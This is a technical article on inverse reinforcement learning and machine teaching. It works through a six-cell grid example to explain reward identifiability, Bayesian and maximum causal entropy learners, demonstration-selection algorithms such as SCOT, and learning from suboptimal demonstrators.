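# Assistance and teaching in inverse reinforcement learning

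## Background: inferring a reward from behaviour, and what a teacher can add

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour what reward it is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the algorithm starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. IRL is mainly used for tasks that people can perform more easily than they can specify. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives walking and driving as examples.

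Most IRL algorithms learn from whatever demonstrations they are given. A smaller literature studies what changes when someone who already knows the reward chooses the demonstrations. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze et al., 2019) describes a learner assisted by a helpful teacher, and "assisted IRL" is a convenient name for this arrangement. The teacher knows the reward, and the learner has to infer it. "Assistant" has the opposite meaning in the neighbouring literature on assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows and the machine is the assistant.

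### A grid with one costly cell

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) uses an example small enough to work through by hand, a grid with two rows of three cells. The episode ends when the agent reaches the exit, which is the top left cell. The top middle cell is grey and the other five, including the exit, are white. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is.

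The grid is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. An MDP consists of states (here the cells), actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ. Brown and Niekum set γ to 0.9, so a reward four steps away is multiplied by about 0.66. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

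Most work on teaching assumes that the reward is linear in features of the state: R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and the reward weights w set how much each feature counts. The grid has two features, "white" and "grey", with weights w₀ and w₁. Suppose the true weights are −1 and −3, so every step carries a penalty, and the penalty is three times as large in the grey cell.

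The feature expectations of a policy π are μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗφ(sₜ)], the discounted amount of each feature that the policy is expected to accumulate. Because the reward is linear in the features, the policy's expected return is w·μ(π), a shortcut used throughout the subject. An agent that starts in the top right corner can go left through the grey cell or take the detour along the bottom row, which passes through five white cells. The direct route has feature expectations of (1.81, 0.9) and the detour (4.095, 0). Under the true weights, the direct route returns −4.51 and the detour −4.095, so the agent takes the detour.

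### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

An observer who sees the detour and knows everything about the grid except the weights can infer two constraints on them. The detour is at least as good as the direct route when 4.095w₀ ≥ 1.81w₀ + 0.9w₁, which simplifies to w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. Heading for the exit requires w₀ ≤ 0, since otherwise the agent would do better to stay on white cells forever. Brown and Niekum show that these two inequalities describe the policy's whole behavioural equivalence class, the infinite set of all reward functions under which the policy is optimal.

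One of them is the reward that is zero everywhere, which is consistent with any behaviour because it makes every policy optimal. Multiplying the weights by a positive number also does not change which policies are optimal, so (−10, −30) leads to the same detour as (−1, −3). *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats such rescaling as a change of units, and treats a constant added to every state as "background" reward that the agent gets for free. Adding a constant c makes no difference to the optimal policy in a process that never ends, because it adds c/(1−γ) to the return of every policy. In a grid with an exit, it can change the optimal policy, because the agent can influence how long it goes on collecting the constant. For example, subtracting 1 from every cell changes the weights from (−1, −3) to (−2, −4), and the agent then cuts through the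 grey cell to get out sooner.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change. It takes any function Φ that gives each state a number (its potential), with zero at the terminal state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. If the bottom right cell has potential 4 and every other cell 0, stepping into that cell earns a bonus of 3.6. Stepping out on the next move subtracts 4, which one more step of discounting shrinks to 3.6, so the agent on the detour gains nothing. The same cancellation occurs along every path, so the return from a given start changes only by the potential of the starting state, whatever the agent does. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that positive linear transformations and shaping preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change may fail to do so unless one assumes more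 about the MDP. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an intuition for this: shaping and positive rescaling of the reward correspond exactly to multiplying the return by a positive constant and adding a constant of either sign (an affine transformation).

These changes are harmless in every environment. Within a single environment, rewards can differ in many other ways and still produce the same policy, which causes the practical trouble. The weights (−1, −3) and (−1, −100) differ by neither scale nor shaping, yet both produce the same policy in the grid. If the detour were two white cells longer, it would return −5.22, so an agent with the first weights would walk through the grey cell, while an agent with the second would still go round. Gleave and Toyer make the same distinction. An observer may ignore scale and shaping, but other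 differences do alter the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that no demonstration visited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that a reward can fit behaviour in one environment perfectly and still take arbitrary expected values wherever a new environment has different transition probabilities. That proof lets the reward depend on the state the agent moves into, which the form w·φ(s) rules out, so choosing the features removes some of the ambiguity by assumption.

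A demonstrator who makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than a flawless one, provided the observer understands how the mistakes arise. Suppose that the demonstrator makes an error less often the more reward it would lose, and that the observer knows the level of noise. The frequency of mistakes then carries information about how bad they are. Skalse and colleagues show that under two standard models of such noise, the demonstrator's policy determines the reward, including its scale, up to shaping and a redistribution of reward among successor states that keeps each action's expected reward the same. In the grid, all white cells must give the same reward whatever comes next, which rules out both of these changes, so an observer with unlimited noisy demonstrations could determine both weights. The result needs infinite data and a correct model of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues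 acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit such models perfectly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability result to more general state and action spaces. There too, in a fixed environment, the reward is determined only up to shaping and changes on events that have probability zero under the demonstrator's policy.

### What "recovering the reward" can mean

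Because so many rewards fit the same behaviour, a claim that a learner has recovered the reward needs to say how close the inferred reward must be to the true one. In the table, the true weights are (−1, −3), and the entries show what a learner would do from the top right corner if it inferred different weights. The loss is the return the learner gives up, measured with the true weights.

| Inferred weights (white, grey) | Route from the top right | Loss |
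|---|---|---|
| (−1, −3) | detour | 0 |
| (−10, −30) | detour | 0 |
| (−1, −100) | detour | 0 |
| (−1, −2.539) | the two routes tie | 0.21 if it picks evenly |
| (−1, −2) | through the grey cell | 0.41 |
| (−2, −4) | through the grey cell | 0.41 |
| (0, 0) | any | depends on how it breaks ties |

Under the most demanding standard, the learner succeeds when its estimated weights lie within a small distance of a chosen target. The estimate (−1, −100) fails badly by this standard, although the learner behaves perfectly in the grid.

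A weaker standard requires only a reward in the behavioural equivalence class of the teacher's policy. This standard divides the first five table rows that have non-zero weights, with (−1, −2) outside the class. Brown and Niekum adopt it as the route to a good policy because, they argue, the learner loses nothing by using any non-constant reward in the class. That is true in the interior of the class but not always on its edge. With (−1, −2.539) the two routes are equally good, and a learner that divides its choices evenly among optimal actions, as Brown and Niekum assume, goes through the grey cell half the time. A careful teacher would therefore want the learner to infer a reward strictly inside the class.

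The third standard measures how much expected reward the learner loses by acting on the inferred weights. Brown and Niekum define this policy loss as Loss(w\*, ŵ) = w\*·(μ(π\*) − μ(π̂)), where w\* is the true weight vector, ŵ the inferred one, and π\* and π̂ the policies that are optimal under each. Success means a loss of at most some tolerance ε. The loss depends on where the agent starts. The weights (−1, −2) mislead the learner only in the top right corner. If the agent is equally likely to start in any of the five cells other than the exit, the average loss is 0.083, so a teacher with a tolerance of 0.1 could stop teaching at that point. Kamalaruban and colleagues also use a difference in expected reward, and add a stricter measure of behaviour, the distance between how often the teacher and the learner visit each state-action pair.

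In a fixed grid, even flawless demonstrations cannot teach particular weights on their own, because (−1, −100) fits every demonstration that (−1, −3) could produce. A teacher who wants particular weights has to use something else as well. Kamalaruban and colleagues' most powerful teacher knows the learner's update rule and current estimate, and picks demonstrations that push the estimate towards the target weights. Its purpose is still to give the learner weights under which the learner's policy earns nearly as much as the teacher's. Demonstrations alone can teach the equivalence class, provided that the learner rules out every reward that makes a demonstrated action suboptimal. Low policy loss then follows, apart from ties, though the learner can also reach it before identifying the equivalence class.

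### Two learners

How much a demonstration achieves depends on what the learner does with it. Two models of the learner dominate the work on teaching.

Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. The learner begins with a prior probability for each candidate reward and updates it on the demonstrator's actions. It models the demonstrator as someone who chooses better actions more often, according to a softmax rule:

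P(D | R) = ∏ exp(αQ\*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(αQ\*(s,b))

The product runs over the state-action pairs in the demonstrations D. Q\*(s,a) is the return under the candidate reward R from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally, and α represents confidence that the demonstrator acts optimally. Multiplying this likelihood by the prior and normalising gives the posterior, a probability distribution over rewards.

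Suppose the demonstrator stands in the top right corner and moves down. With α = 1, that action has probability 0.36 under (−1, −3) and 0.11 under (−1, −1), the reward that favours the direct route. A learner that initially gave the two rewards equal probability now gives (−1, −3) a probability of 76%. With α = 10, the action's probabilities under the two rewards are 0.98 and about one in a million. As α grows without limit, the likelihood falls to zero for every reward under which the demonstrated action is not optimal, and the Bayesian learner simply rules out those rewards. Brown and Niekum rely on this limit when they treat demonstrations as constraints.

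The same calculation shows a difficulty for teachers. With α = 1, the probability of moving down is 0.47 under the weights (−1, −100), which is higher than under the true weights, because an agent with such a large penalty for the grey cell would almost never enter it by mistake. Each flawless demonstration from that corner therefore favours an exaggerated penalty over the true one, and only the prior or other evidence limits the learner's estimate.

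Maximum causal entropy (MCE) IRL returns a single estimate of the reward, whereas Bayesian IRL returns a distribution over rewards. It builds on an observation in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which models the expert as maximising a reward linear in known features. If a learner's policy has the same feature expectations as the expert's, both earn the same return under any weights, including the unknown true ones. Abbeel and Ng used this to show that their algorithm comes close to the expert's performance even though it may never find the expert's reward.

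Many policies can match the same feature expectations, and MCE IRL needs a way to choose. It picks the policy with the greatest causal entropy, the discounted sum of the randomness in the agent's choice of action at each step given the state it is in. The principle is to assume nothing about the demonstrator beyond what the data force on the learner. Gleave and Toyer derive the solution by the method of Lagrange multipliers, which attaches a price to each constraint. Here there is one constraint per feature, and the prices turn out to be the reward weights. For given weights the policy satisfies the soft Bellman equations:

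π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)

T(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s. V is a smoothed maximum over the actions, so worse actions keep some probability. Bayesian IRL uses a similar softmax, but its demonstrator may make a mistake now and expects to act perfectly afterwards, whereas the MCE demonstrator also accounts for its own randomness at later steps.

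The batch form of the algorithm uses a fixed set of demonstrations. It alternates between solving the soft Bellman equations for its current weights and updating those weights by w ← w − η(μ(π) − μ(D)), where μ(D) is the average discounted feature count in the demonstrations and η is a step size. Suppose that the learner currently takes each of the two routes from the top right half the time. Its discounted count for "grey" is 0.45 and the demonstrator's is zero, so the grey weight falls. Its count for "white" is 1.14 lower than the demonstrator's, so the white weight rises. Both changes make the detour more attractive to the learner.

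With flawless demonstrations, this procedure never converges. A soft policy always gives the grey cell some probability, but the demonstrations never visit it, so every update lowers the grey weight a little further. Kamalaruban and colleagues limit this decrease by confining the weights to a ball of fixed radius. As in the Bayesian case, the learner infers an exaggerated penalty from the absence of mistakes.

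The choice between the two learners has largely depended on the scale of the problem. Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that researchers had applied MCE methods to high-dimensional continuous control, but had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple settings such as small, discrete MDPs. The Bayesian learner is still useful to a teacher because its posterior shows which wrong hypotheses remain plausible.

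### Teaching as an optimisation problem

Machine teaching turns the usual question of machine learning around. The target is known to the teacher, the learning algorithm is fixed, and the teacher looks for the cheapest training data that lead the algorithm to the target. Brown and Niekum use the following form:

minimise TeachingCost(D) subject to TeachingRisk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = MachineLearning(D)

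D is the training set and θ̂ is the model the learner infers from it. For IRL, D is a set of demonstrations, θ̂ is the inferred weight vector, and the risk is the policy loss. The cost is usually the number of demonstrations, though a teacher could also assign a higher cost to those that are dangerous to perform.

The constraint depends on what the learner infers, which makes the problem hard in two ways. First, a training set that works for one learner may fail with another, so the teacher needs a model of the learner. Second, checking a candidate set requires running the learner on it. A 9×9 grid with one candidate demonstration per cell has more than 10²⁴ possible sets, each with its own IRL problem to solve, so the teacher cannot try them all.

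The teaching dimension, a standard measure of how hard a class of concepts is to teach, comes from Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns's 1995 work. It is the number of examples a teacher must choose to rule out every other concept in the class when teaching the hardest one. For example, suppose there are 1,000 points in a row and a rule labels every point from some cutoff onwards as positive. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the range each time and may need ten questions. A teacher needs only two examples, the last negative point and the first positive one. Xiaojin Zhu's 2015 work on machine teaching replaced the learner that merely discards inconsistent concepts with a specified learning algorithm, so the size of the smallest sufficient set of examples depends on the learner as well as the target. Brown and Niekum apply the idea to IRL to measure how difficult a task is to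 teach. The policy in the six-cell grid can be taught with a single demonstration.

The demonstration has to be the right one, and much of what a learner can infer from it depends on where it starts. A run that starts in the bottom right corner goes left along the bottom row and up to the exit, and it establishes only that w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0. Equal weights remain possible, and a learner that settled on them would take the direct route from the top right. A run that starts in the top right corner establishes the whole equivalence class. The teacher has less freedom over what happens after the start. In Kamalaruban and colleagues' setting, it can only execute its own policy and select among the trajectories that policy allows.

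A teacher can also control the order of the demonstrations, though order does not always matter. A learner that computes the full Bayesian posterior reaches the same result in any order, because the likelihood is a product. For an MCE learner that updates after every demonstration, the order does matter, because the effect of each demonstration depends on the learner's current estimate.

The teacher may also be able to explain the features. If the learner does not distinguish grey from white, it has one weight for all six cells, and the only value consistent with the detour is zero, which makes all routes equally good. More demonstrations of the detour will not help, because the learner needs to be told that a cell's colour matters.

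## Selecting the smallest sufficient set of demonstrations

Even when the learner can tell grey from white, the teacher still has to choose which demonstrations to show it. The goal is for the learner to end up with a reward in the behavioural equivalence class of the teacher's policy, so the choice depends on which rewards each demonstrated action rules out.

### What one action rules out

Suppose that an optimal demonstrator takes action a in state s. Then a must be worth at least as much as any other action b, so Q(s,a) ≥ Q(s,b). Write μ(s,a) for the discounted features that an agent accumulates by taking a in s and following the teacher's policy from then on. With a linear reward, the inequality becomes

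w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

The bracket is a fixed vector, so the weights that satisfy the inequality form a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. Each alternative the demonstrator did not choose gives one such half-space. The table shows this for the top right corner of the six-cell grid, where the teacher moves down. Moving up or right hits the wall and wastes a step before the detour.

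| Move from the top right | White | Grey | What choosing "down" implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | 4.095 | 0 | |
| left | 1.81 | 0.9 | w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ |
| up or right | 4.686 | 0 | w₀ ≤ 0 |

The teacher's policy chooses one action over three alternatives in each of the five cells other than the exit, which gives fifteen inequalities. Twelve of them reduce to w₀ ≤ 0. Going left instead of up from the bottom middle cell gives w₁ ≤ w₀, leaving the grey cell instead of waiting in it gives w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀, and the choice in the top right corner gives w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀. The behavioural equivalence class is the set of weights that satisfy all fifteen inequalities, a description Ng and Russell derived in 2000.

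The single move down in the table is enough to establish the whole class only if the learner already knows how the teacher would continue after each alternative. A learner that works out the best continuation for each candidate reward infers less. Under the weights (1, −3), for example, an agent does best to stay on white cells forever, and from the top right corner it can do so equally well by moving down, up or right. The move down therefore does not rule out (1, −3), and a learner that adopted those weights might never leave the grid. A complete run to the exit does rule them out, because an agent rewarded for white cells would not have taken the last step.

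Complete runs also differ in how informative they are. One measure is the share of all weight pairs between −1 and 1 that remain possible after a run. The run from the bottom right corner, which establishes w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0, leaves 12.5%, and the run from the top right leaves 4.9%. A Bayesian learner that starts with a uniform prior over these pairs and treats demonstrations as free of error maximises its expected return by acting on the average of the weights still possible. After the bottom right run, that average is (−0.33, −0.67), which has the same proportions as (−1, −2), so from the top right the learner goes through the grey cell. After the top right run, the average is (−0.13, −0.67), and the learner takes the detour.

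### Shrinking the volume of consistent weights

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) turned this measure into a teaching method. Its algorithm draws many weight vectors at random from a hypercube and counts how many satisfy every inequality implied by the demonstrations so far. The count estimates the volume of rewards the learner has not yet ruled out. At each step the algorithm adds the demonstration that reduces this estimate most, and it stops once the estimate falls below a threshold set by the user. If the teacher's policy chooses at random among equally good actions, the algorithm first picks the best starting state, then samples several runs from it and keeps the most informative one.

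Cakmak and Lopes tested the method on four navigation tasks and also used it to coach human teachers. In the first two tasks, an agent had to reach a goal across two kinds of ground. When both kinds carried the same penalty, the algorithm chose a single demonstration from the farthest point where both routes to the goal were equally long. When one kind carried a higher penalty, the algorithm moved the start to the point where the longer route over the less penalized ground was only just better. The other two tasks had two goals, and the algorithm chose demonstrations that started near the point where the preference switched from one goal to the other. A learner that saw optimal demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do equally well in the first two tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two.

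Cakmak and Lopes also prove a guarantee for greedy selection, with a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. They define their objective as minus the remaining volume. Because this is negative, the inequality as printed would imply that the greedy set does better than the best possible set. The theorem makes sense if the objective is instead the volume removed. A greedily chosen set then removes at least 63% of the volume that the best set of the same size could remove. The theorem does not limit how many demonstrations the learner will need.

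Brown and Niekum call this method Uncertainty Volume Minimization and find three faults in it. One is that a small volume does not ensure a low policy loss. In the six-cell grid, with a threshold of 15%, the algorithm would accept the run from the bottom right, but the learner would still go the wrong way from the top right. The algorithm could never reach a threshold of 3%, because the equivalence class fills 4.9% of the square and no optimal demonstration can rule out any of it. The right threshold lies between 3% and 15%, and the user would have to find a new one for every task.

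The volume is also hard to estimate. Exact calculation is intractable in high dimensions, and random sampling fails once the consistent region is small. Suppose a learner with eight features knows only that all eight weights are negative and how they rank. The consistent region is then about one part in 10.3 million of the hypercube. Ten million random samples would put about one point in that region on average, so the estimate could easily be zero even though the learner would still not know how much worse one feature is than the next.

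The remaining fault comes from ties. If two actions a and b are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the learner infers Q(s,a) ≥ Q(s,b) and Q(s,b) ≥ Q(s,a). The two values must then be equal, which confines the consistent weights to a flat surface with zero volume. The algorithm treats zero volume as zero uncertainty, even if with eight features the weights can still vary in seven dimensions. Because it always picks the demonstration that most reduces the volume, it will choose a pair of tied actions as soon as one is available. Brown and Niekum give a small grid in which the algorithm stops for this reason before showing the learner anything about the top right starting cell, or about which of two coloured features is worse. This is a problem for the method because its best demonstrations start in states where actions are nearly tied.

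### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum's alternative uses inequalities instead of volumes. A finite list of inequalities defines the equivalence class, so the teacher can look for the fewest demonstrations that together imply every inequality on the list. This is a set cover problem, where the goal is to choose as few sets as possible from a given collection so that together they contain every item. The algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has five steps.

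1. Find the teacher's optimal policy and compute its feature expectations for every state and action. These satisfy μ(s,a) = φ(s) + γE[μ(s′)], where μ(s′) counts the features from the next state onwards, so the teacher only has to solve a system of linear equations.
2. Write down the inequality for every optimal action and every alternative to it. The six-cell grid gives fifteen.
3. Remove the inequalities that add nothing. Scaling each one to a standard length exposes the duplicates, and four remain in the grid. A linear program, which finds the smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, then tests each of the four. To test w₀ − w₁ ≥ 0, the teacher leaves it out and minimises w₀ − w₁ subject to the others. The minimum is still zero, so the others already imply the inequality and it can go. The same happens to w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀. The two that define the class, w₀ ≤ 0 and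 w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀, survive.
4. Generate candidate demonstrations by following the policy from each possible starting state, and note which of the surviving inequalities each candidate implies. If the policy chooses at random among tied actions, run it several times from each start.
5. Choose the candidate that implies the most inequalities, then the one that implies the most of those still missing, and so on until none is missing. In the grid, the run from the top right implies both, and the algorithm stops after one demonstration.

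The teacher solves one reinforcement learning problem, in the first step. It never has to run the learner, so it avoids solving an IRL problem to check each candidate set.

Brown and Niekum compared the two methods on 20 random 9×9 grids in which every cell had one of eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair. The learner was Bayesian, with a uniform prior and high confidence in the demonstrator (α = 100), and it acted on its most likely reward. For the volume method, they removed the threshold and stopped when no further demonstration reduced the estimate. The table gives averages, and "wrong actions" is the share of states in which the learner's policy chose a suboptimal action.

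| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10,000 samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 |
| SCOT, redundant inequalities kept | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
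| Random optimal pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0.00 |

With ten million samples, the volume method ran for almost three hours per grid and still stopped at about half as many pairs as SCOT used. More samples delayed the false estimate of zero remaining uncertainty but did not prevent it. Ties between actions are only part of the reason. In another test, on 6×6 grids, Brown and Niekum gave both methods a teacher that never varied its choice between tied actions. As they added features, SCOT chose more demonstrations, while the number chosen by the volume method levelled off and even fell slightly.

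Without the linear programs, SCOT showed the learner nearly four times as many pairs, with no benefit (see the row for SCOT with redundant inequalities).

SCOT compares less favorably with random selection than with the volume method. Brown and Niekum drew 20 random pairs from the optimal policy for each grid (the average of 17.70 presumably leaves out repeats) and write that SCOT needs significantly fewer, but the difference in the table is about half a pair. SCOT mainly improved the quality of the set. The learner that saw random pairs chose wrongly in about eight of the 81 cells, against fewer than one for SCOT. Most of those mistakes had little effect on reward, since the policy loss was only 0.015. A teacher who cares only about loss would have gained little in these grids by choosing carefully, at least with this many pairs to show. The experiment does not show how many random pairs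 a learner would need to match SCOT's accuracy. Brown and Niekum also use SCOT as a benchmark for learners that choose their own queries, and as a component of a learner that knows it is being taught.

### How far greedy choice can fall short

The last step of SCOT chooses demonstrations greedily, so it can miss the smallest sufficient set. Suppose six inequalities define the class and the teacher has three candidate demonstrations. The first implies inequalities 1, 2 and 3, the second implies 4, 5 and 6, and the third implies 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy step picks the third demonstration first because it implies the most inequalities. Inequalities 1 and 6 are then missing, and no single demonstration implies both, so the teacher shows all three demonstrations even though the first two would have been enough.

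The shortfall can grow with the size of the problem. Suppose two demonstrations each imply a different 15 of 30 inequalities. Four other demonstrations imply 16, 8, 4 and 2 inequalities without overlap, and each takes half of its inequalities from each group of 15. A greedy teacher first picks the demonstration that implies 16, which leaves 7 inequalities in each group. The teacher then picks the one that implies 8, because either of the original two would now add only 7, and picks the last two for the same reason. The teacher shows four demonstrations where two suffice. Each further doubling of the number of inequalities can add one more unnecessary demonstration, so no constant factor limits the excess.

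Brown and Niekum nevertheless state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations. Taken literally, this would mean that SCOT can use fewer demonstrations than the minimum, since the factor is below one. If they meant that the minimum is at least 63% of the number SCOT uses, the greedy set could be at most 1.58 times the minimum size, and the example with 30 inequalities exceeds that ratio. Their one-sentence proof cites general results on greedy algorithms by Wolsey and by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. The proof relies only on the set-cover structure of the IRL problem, so a counterexample for set cover is enough to refute it.

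The factor of 1 − 1/e comes from a related problem, maximum coverage, in which the teacher may show only a fixed number of demonstrations and wants to cover as many inequalities as possible. The guarantee also applies to SCOT. If ten demonstrations could define the class, SCOT's first ten will supply at least 63% of the inequalities, though the missing ones may be those that matter most to the policy loss. The standard bound for greedy set cover limits how many demonstrations SCOT needs to supply every inequality. The greedy set is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times as large as the smallest one, where d is the largest number of inequalities that any single demonstration implies, so the factor grows logarithmically with d.

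Bharti, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent*, give a logarithmic bound for a closely related learner that imitates the teacher directly, without inferring a reward. It scores each action in each state by a weighted sum of features and takes the action with the highest score. As before, a demonstrated action confines the weights to an intersection of half-spaces, linear programs remove the redundant ones, and the teacher faces a set-cover problem. They prove that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm is likely to find it in every case. They state that greedy selection comes within a factor of log(|A| − 1) of the smallest set's size, where |A| is the number of actions, because one demonstrated action rules out at most |A| − 1 alternatives. That formula omits a constant (with two actions it would give zero),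 but the growth rate is right.

The same reasoning gives a usable bound for the 9×9 grids. Each state-action pair implies at most three inequalities, so SCOT's sets were at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 times as large as necessary. If SCOT's candidates included every optimal pair, the smallest sets that define the class had at least 9.4 pairs on average. The volume method's sets averaged 8.45 pairs, so at least some of them were too small to define the class, whatever pairs they contained.

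In practice, greedy selection may come much closer to the minimum than the bound guarantees. Bharti and colleagues built a family of problems whose smallest sets they could work out by hand, and the greedy version found a set of the minimum size in all twelve sizes they tried. Their other example is a game with six slots, in which the player must pick the slot whose diamond has the most edges, or the rightmost such slot if several tie. Two of the 15,624 possible boards are enough to teach this rule to a learner whose two features are the slot number and the number of edges. In one, the winning diamond is at the far left and the diamond at the far right has one edge fewer, which shows that an extra edge outweighs any advantage of position. The other has a tie, which shows that the player should pick the rightmost of the tied slots.

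SCOT can also show more than is necessary because it always teaches the whole equivalence class, even though the teaching problem allows some policy loss. If the agent starts in a random cell of the six-cell grid and the teacher accepts an average loss of 0.1, the run from the bottom right is enough, ignoring ties, but SCOT would reject it.

### Assumptions

Everything so far assumes that the demonstrations are flawless and that the learner treats them as flawless. Brown and Niekum show that three kinds of learner then enforce the inequality Q(s,a) ≥ Q(s,b) for every demonstrated action a and every alternative b: Bayesian IRL in the limit of full confidence, maximum likelihood IRL, and policy matching, which looks for a reward whose optimal policy reproduces the demonstrated actions. The maximum causal entropy learner does not, because it models every demonstrator as taking some suboptimal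 actions. If a learner does enforce the inequalities, a single mistake can permanently rule out the true reward. For example, if the demonstrator goes left by mistake from the top right corner, the learner infers w₁ ≥ 2.539w₀, which excludes the true weights (−1, −3).

The teacher and learner must also agree on the environment's dynamics. The inequalities compare the path taken with paths not taken, so the learner has to predict where those would have led. If it believes the detour is two cells longer than it is, then from the same demonstration it infers w₁ ≤ 3.786w₀, which again excludes the true weights. The teacher must know the learner's features, and the true reward must be a weighted sum of them. For continuous spaces, where no list of inequalities can be complete, Brown and Niekum propose using a representative sample of starting states.

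### What imperfect demonstrators still reveal

The least realistic of these assumptions is that the demonstrator is flawless. A learner can replace it with a weaker assumption and still work with linear constraints. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) suppose that each demonstrator has a declared bound ε on how much less return it gets than an optimal policy. The learner keeps every reward under which the demonstrator's shortfall is at most ε. When ε is zero, this is the usual requirement that the demonstrator be optimal.

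The six-cell grid shows how such a bound can narrow the range of possible weights. Multiplying the weights by ten also multiplies the shortfall by ten, so the bound only has meaning at a fixed scale. Here the white weight is fixed at −1. A careless demonstrator cuts through the grey cell from the top right, with a shortfall of 0.41 under the true weights. The learner knows that the demonstrator's shortfall never exceeds 0.5. The grey weight w₁ must therefore be at least −3.09, because a larger penalty would put the shortcut over that bound. A flawless run gives only an upper limit, w₁ ≤ −2.54. Together, the two runs confine w₁ to a narrow interval around its true value of −3.

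The learner's inference depends on the declared bound on the demonstrator's shortfall. If the learner believed that the careless demonstrator never gave up more than 0.3, it would infer w₁ ≥ −2.87, which excludes the true value. If it allowed for a shortfall of 5, it would infer only that w₁ ≥ −8.09.

Kim and colleagues give each state-action pair its own reward and fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one. Each demonstrator's bound becomes a linear constraint once the learner adds a variable for the value of each state. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible reward set, and a new demonstrator can only shrink it. They note that earlier work had shown that suboptimal demonstrators narrow down the reward when an optimal one is also present, and they ask what the learner can recover without an optimal demonstrator.

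They give two answers, both of which assume the declared bounds are correct. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. The truly optimal policy is then nearly optimal under every feasible reward. It falls short by at most the mixture's average bound plus the distance between the mixture and the optimal policy, measured as the summed difference in how often they visit each state-action pair.

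The second answer requires a varied enough collection of demonstrators, none of which has to be close to optimal. A reward counts as wrong if the truly optimal policy falls short by more than some amount δ under it. To rule out a wrong reward, the theorem requires a demonstrator whose bound is nearly tight, meaning that its shortfall under some correct reward is within δ of the bound. The optimal policy's lead over this demonstrator must also be larger under the wrong reward than under that correct one. The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward then exceeds its bound, which rules that reward out. If such a demonstrator exists for every wrong reward, the feasible set contains no wrong rewards, and a finite number of demonstrators can be enough. The learner cannot check this condition from its data because the condition depends on the optimal policy, which the learner does not have.

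A test on 20×20 grids follows this second case. Each grid had 20 shortcut portals, and each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the others. The learner saw 100 runs from each demonstrator, with a declared bound of 0.1 throughout. Kim and colleagues then measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the average shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 for the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 for a maximum entropy learner. The maximum entropy learner fits one reward to all the data, so it treats behaviour that most demonstrators share as rewarding, even when that behaviour is a mistake. When each additional demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the previous one, until the last knew all 20, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002 for the feasible-set method and from 0.594 to 0.330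 for maximum entropy.

This measure is the reverse of policy loss, since it applies the inferred reward to the true policy. The feasible set always contains a constant reward, which would score a perfect zero on this measure but teach the learner nothing. Kim and colleagues avoid it by picking the feasible reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be poor. The method's success is therefore partly due to knowing what bad behaviour looks like. The method also needs bounds, which a learner may not know in practice. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown bounds by starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

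## Choosing tasks and questions: the learner's choice against the teacher's

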